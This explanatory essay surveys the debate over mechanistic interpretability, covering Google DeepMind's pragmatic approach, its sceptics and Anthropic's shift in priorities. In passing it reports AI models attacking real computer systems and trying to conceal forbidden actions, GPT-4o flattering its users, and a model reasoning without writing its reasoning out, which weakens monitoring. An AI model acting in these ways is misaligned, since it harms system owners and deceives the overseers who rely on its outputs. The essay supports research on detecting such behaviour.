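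Google DeepMind argues that if AGI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current ones. It accepts that basic science would look more attractive to someone who expects AGI to be wildly different from language models, but it doubts that anyone can easily tell which discoveries will carry over, since much of the field's existing work doesn't transfer well. It makes an exception for topics such as superposition, which have stayed relevant for years across different architectures.

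### How close is complete understanding?

Gao's evidence of progress comes from small language models that OpenAI trained to have very few connections. Researchers could explain some of the models' behaviours with about six attention channels and neurons. The GPT-2 circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John" contains 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and it leaves out the MLPs. The new circuits are far simpler, although the behaviours they explain are of roughly similar complexity.

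They also passed a slightly harder test. OpenAI replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all kinds of training text, which help the circuit less than the averages over similar sentences used for GPT-2.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI built the models to be easy to interpret. Gao thinks researchers can probably extend the approach to ordinary models, perhaps by connecting a sparse model to part of an existing one. Even in the sparse models, randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every existing technique also scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that Gao's group can devise, which Gao thinks leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

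One reader asked what "full understanding" would mean. Nobody could hold every detail of a large model in mind, so it might mean being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain that a model won't lie in some situation, a person would have to rule out a hidden mechanism anywhere in the network, which again requires knowing everything. A more modest goal is to have good reasons for an answer without certainty. Self-repair makes even this difficult, and the reader saw little difference between this goal and the pragmatic approach.

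The objection seems right about certainty, but how long researchers will wait for results is still a useful distinction. Another participant in the discussion would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, whereas Google DeepMind aims to see signs of success within two weeks.

### Would early tests prevent great discoveries?

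A two-week test may favour small results over important ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this objection in a comment on Segerie's post, writing that big breakthroughs create possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Ngo made a similar objection to Google DeepMind's plan, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would make possible, and that they might have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to produce benefits within a decade.

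Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. Researchers can start without a proxy task, follow their curiosity for a fixed period, and then look for a task that their discovery helps with. If they find none, they can extend the project once, though the team allows more time in areas where experiments are slow, such as designing new architectures.

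The team also says that interpretability has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it. This would justify moving some people to practical problems even if basic science is valuable. But the team admits it can't easily tell whether complete reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded, so the claim is mostly an impression.

Newton and Darwin aren't very strong evidence for the other side, because we remember the people whose curiosity led somewhere. To compare the two policies fairly, we would also need to count those who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. One reader replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers.

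Google DeepMind regards Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic as unusually successful. The team explores a strange behaviour freely with features, probes and steering, and uses objective tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end. Lindsey is wary of concentrating on such tasks too early. Google DeepMind thinks the team's strengths justify this freedom and that most researchers should follow stricter rules. That may be true, but some of the best results in the field came from people who did not follow those rules.

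### Are neural networks too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that either patience or better tests will help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, they argue that neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour results from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

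Their strongest argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave things out. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, the model would not have needed to be so large. The explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases, where systems often go wrong.

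Researchers explained almost everything about a network trained to do modular addition, but a single line of code can replace that network. No one has a comparably short replacement for a language model.

The argument counts against complete explanations of whole models, but not against good explanations of particular behaviours. A programmer can explain why a large program crashes without describing the rest of it. Similarly, researchers found out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, without explaining how it writes poetry. Google DeepMind largely agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott about how networks are structured. It thinks networks contain some clear structure that accounts for their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that researchers have barely begun to understand. Unlike them, it concludes that the clear structure is worth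 studying even if the rest stays obscure.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised parts of the model. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, researchers took months to find components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

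That judgement was too harsh even when Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote it, since Lindsey and colleagues had already published their study of Claude's advance planning. But much of the practical success since then supports the alternative they recommend, representation engineering, which works from the top down by studying patterns across many neurons. They have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. The misuse probes at Google and Anthropic also read patterns across many neurons.

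The two sides may differ less than the essay suggests. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and cells, and that none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. An explanation of a model based on patterns across thousands of neurons can still describe a mechanism. This answers the charge that mechanistic research has to start from the smallest parts, but not the complaint about the field's record.

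### Potts's answers to the sceptics

Potts (2025), a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, answers several of these doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that biologists keep trying to understand organisms that nobody designed, so AI researchers have no excuse for giving up on closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do, but this doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Segerie had also noted that a model can rely on things outside itself, such as a recipe book it follows, so its weights alone may not explain what it does.

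Some sceptics think AI is a branch of engineering that advances by trial and error and needs little theory. Potts replies that structural engineers need models of wind and epidemiologists need genetics. Potts also argues that interpretability has already helped to improve models, citing the induction head's influence on new architectures, a 2013 visualisation method that led to a record-breaking image classifier, and research on how transformers represent word order, which helped them handle much longer texts. These improvements are real, but Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept every example and still doubt that tracing circuits is worthwhile.

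Potts found AI safety the hardest case to defend. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote that a meaningful role for interpretability in this case would have been convincing, and that the field still had no such success.

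Potts thinks that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should spend heavily on teams of people and AIs that test its behaviour for weaknesses. They should also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because those tests would eventually stop being enough. Potts also advised the field to rely less on AI safety to justify its work. Anthropic's later work on Claude's answers in Russian is close to the success story Potts was missing, although it used natural language autoencoders rather than a circuit.

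### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of complete reverse-engineering. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research, but now studies how models think and generalise at several levels of detail instead of always breaking them down into their smallest parts.

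Lindsey gives three reasons. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs to find out why. Reading their outputs and written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Finally, alignment training often generalises poorly, and the team hopes to predict how a given kind of training will affect behaviour elsewhere.

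These are strong reasons to want better tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools can meet the need. In Anthropic's investigation of the attacks, the evidence from Mythos 5's internals was inconclusive, and investigators learned more from prompts and reruns. The change does show that the two teams with some of the best access to large models and computing power have independently decided to put fewer resources into complete explanations. They could both be wrong, and both work for companies that need to release products, although Google DeepMind denies that pressure to be useful to Google influenced its decision.

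### Does scoring by results crowd out explanation?

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this shift will leave the field with neither good tools nor good explanations. It describes two ways to judge research, by what researchers learn about a model and by how much they improve a chosen measure, such as the share of lies a monitor catches. Improvements are easier to see, so teams gradually stop paying attention to what they learn. Work on internals also takes more resources than prompting but has to outperform it to continue. The research that remains may then be whatever improved the chosen measure, whether or not anyone learned from it.

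The history of SAEs gives this worry some support. Google DeepMind reduced its work on them after poor results on tasks with known answers, even though it considers them good at revealing things nobody was looking for. Discovery is hard to score in advance, so a method that mainly suggests hypotheses will tend to look worse than it is. But researchers still work on explanation. Anthropic's researchers published the Jacobian lens, a piece of basic research, in the year their priorities were changing.

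The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which it concludes may fail both as a useful tool and as an explanation. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a phrase, and some of the descriptions are invented. The post is right that a fluent description isn't a mechanistic explanation. But in the Russian case, such descriptions helped researchers learn something true about the model and find data they could repair, even though the tool itself is hard to explain.

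Supporters of proxy tasks can also reply that an explanation without consequences can't be checked. This is a good reason to demand predictions, but they needn't be useful ones. Ablating the key frequencies in a network that adds numbers had no practical value, but it was an excellent test of the explanation of how the network adds. A useful result can also be poor evidence for the theory behind it, as when Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact worked even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

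### Prediction, control and explanation

Outside AI too, people can often predict, control or explain something without being able to do all three. They can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but they can't prevent it by moving the needle. Astronomers can explain an eclipse but can't stop it. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

Williams and colleagues, who draw on the philosophy of science, say that a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. Such an explanation is useful for control because it shows what someone could change, which a description that merely fits the behaviour does not, however accurate it is.

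Some philosophers think that good causal explanations don't always need a mechanism, and that it can be enough to know that changing one thing reliably changes another. If they are right, a well-controlled experiment that ablates a refusal direction already explains why the altered model complies, although it doesn't show how the direction normally becomes active or which later components respond to it.

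Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behaviour as inferior evidence. Two models can give the same correct answers but make different mistakes, and those mistakes can reveal which algorithm each uses. Researchers also can't work out what an internal component is for without knowing how it affects the model's behaviour. The shutdown investigation, which relied only on prompts and written reasoning, was therefore a legitimate way to test an explanation, though it could not identify the mechanism inside the model.

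Explanatory pluralists accept different explanations for different purposes. A team that wants to detect requests about weapons with little compute can use a probe without knowing how the model recognises them. If the team also wants to know whether the probe will still work after a new kind of training, it has to find out what the probe responds to and whether the training is likely to change that. This takes more than a high score on last year's test, though it doesn't require a complete map of the network.
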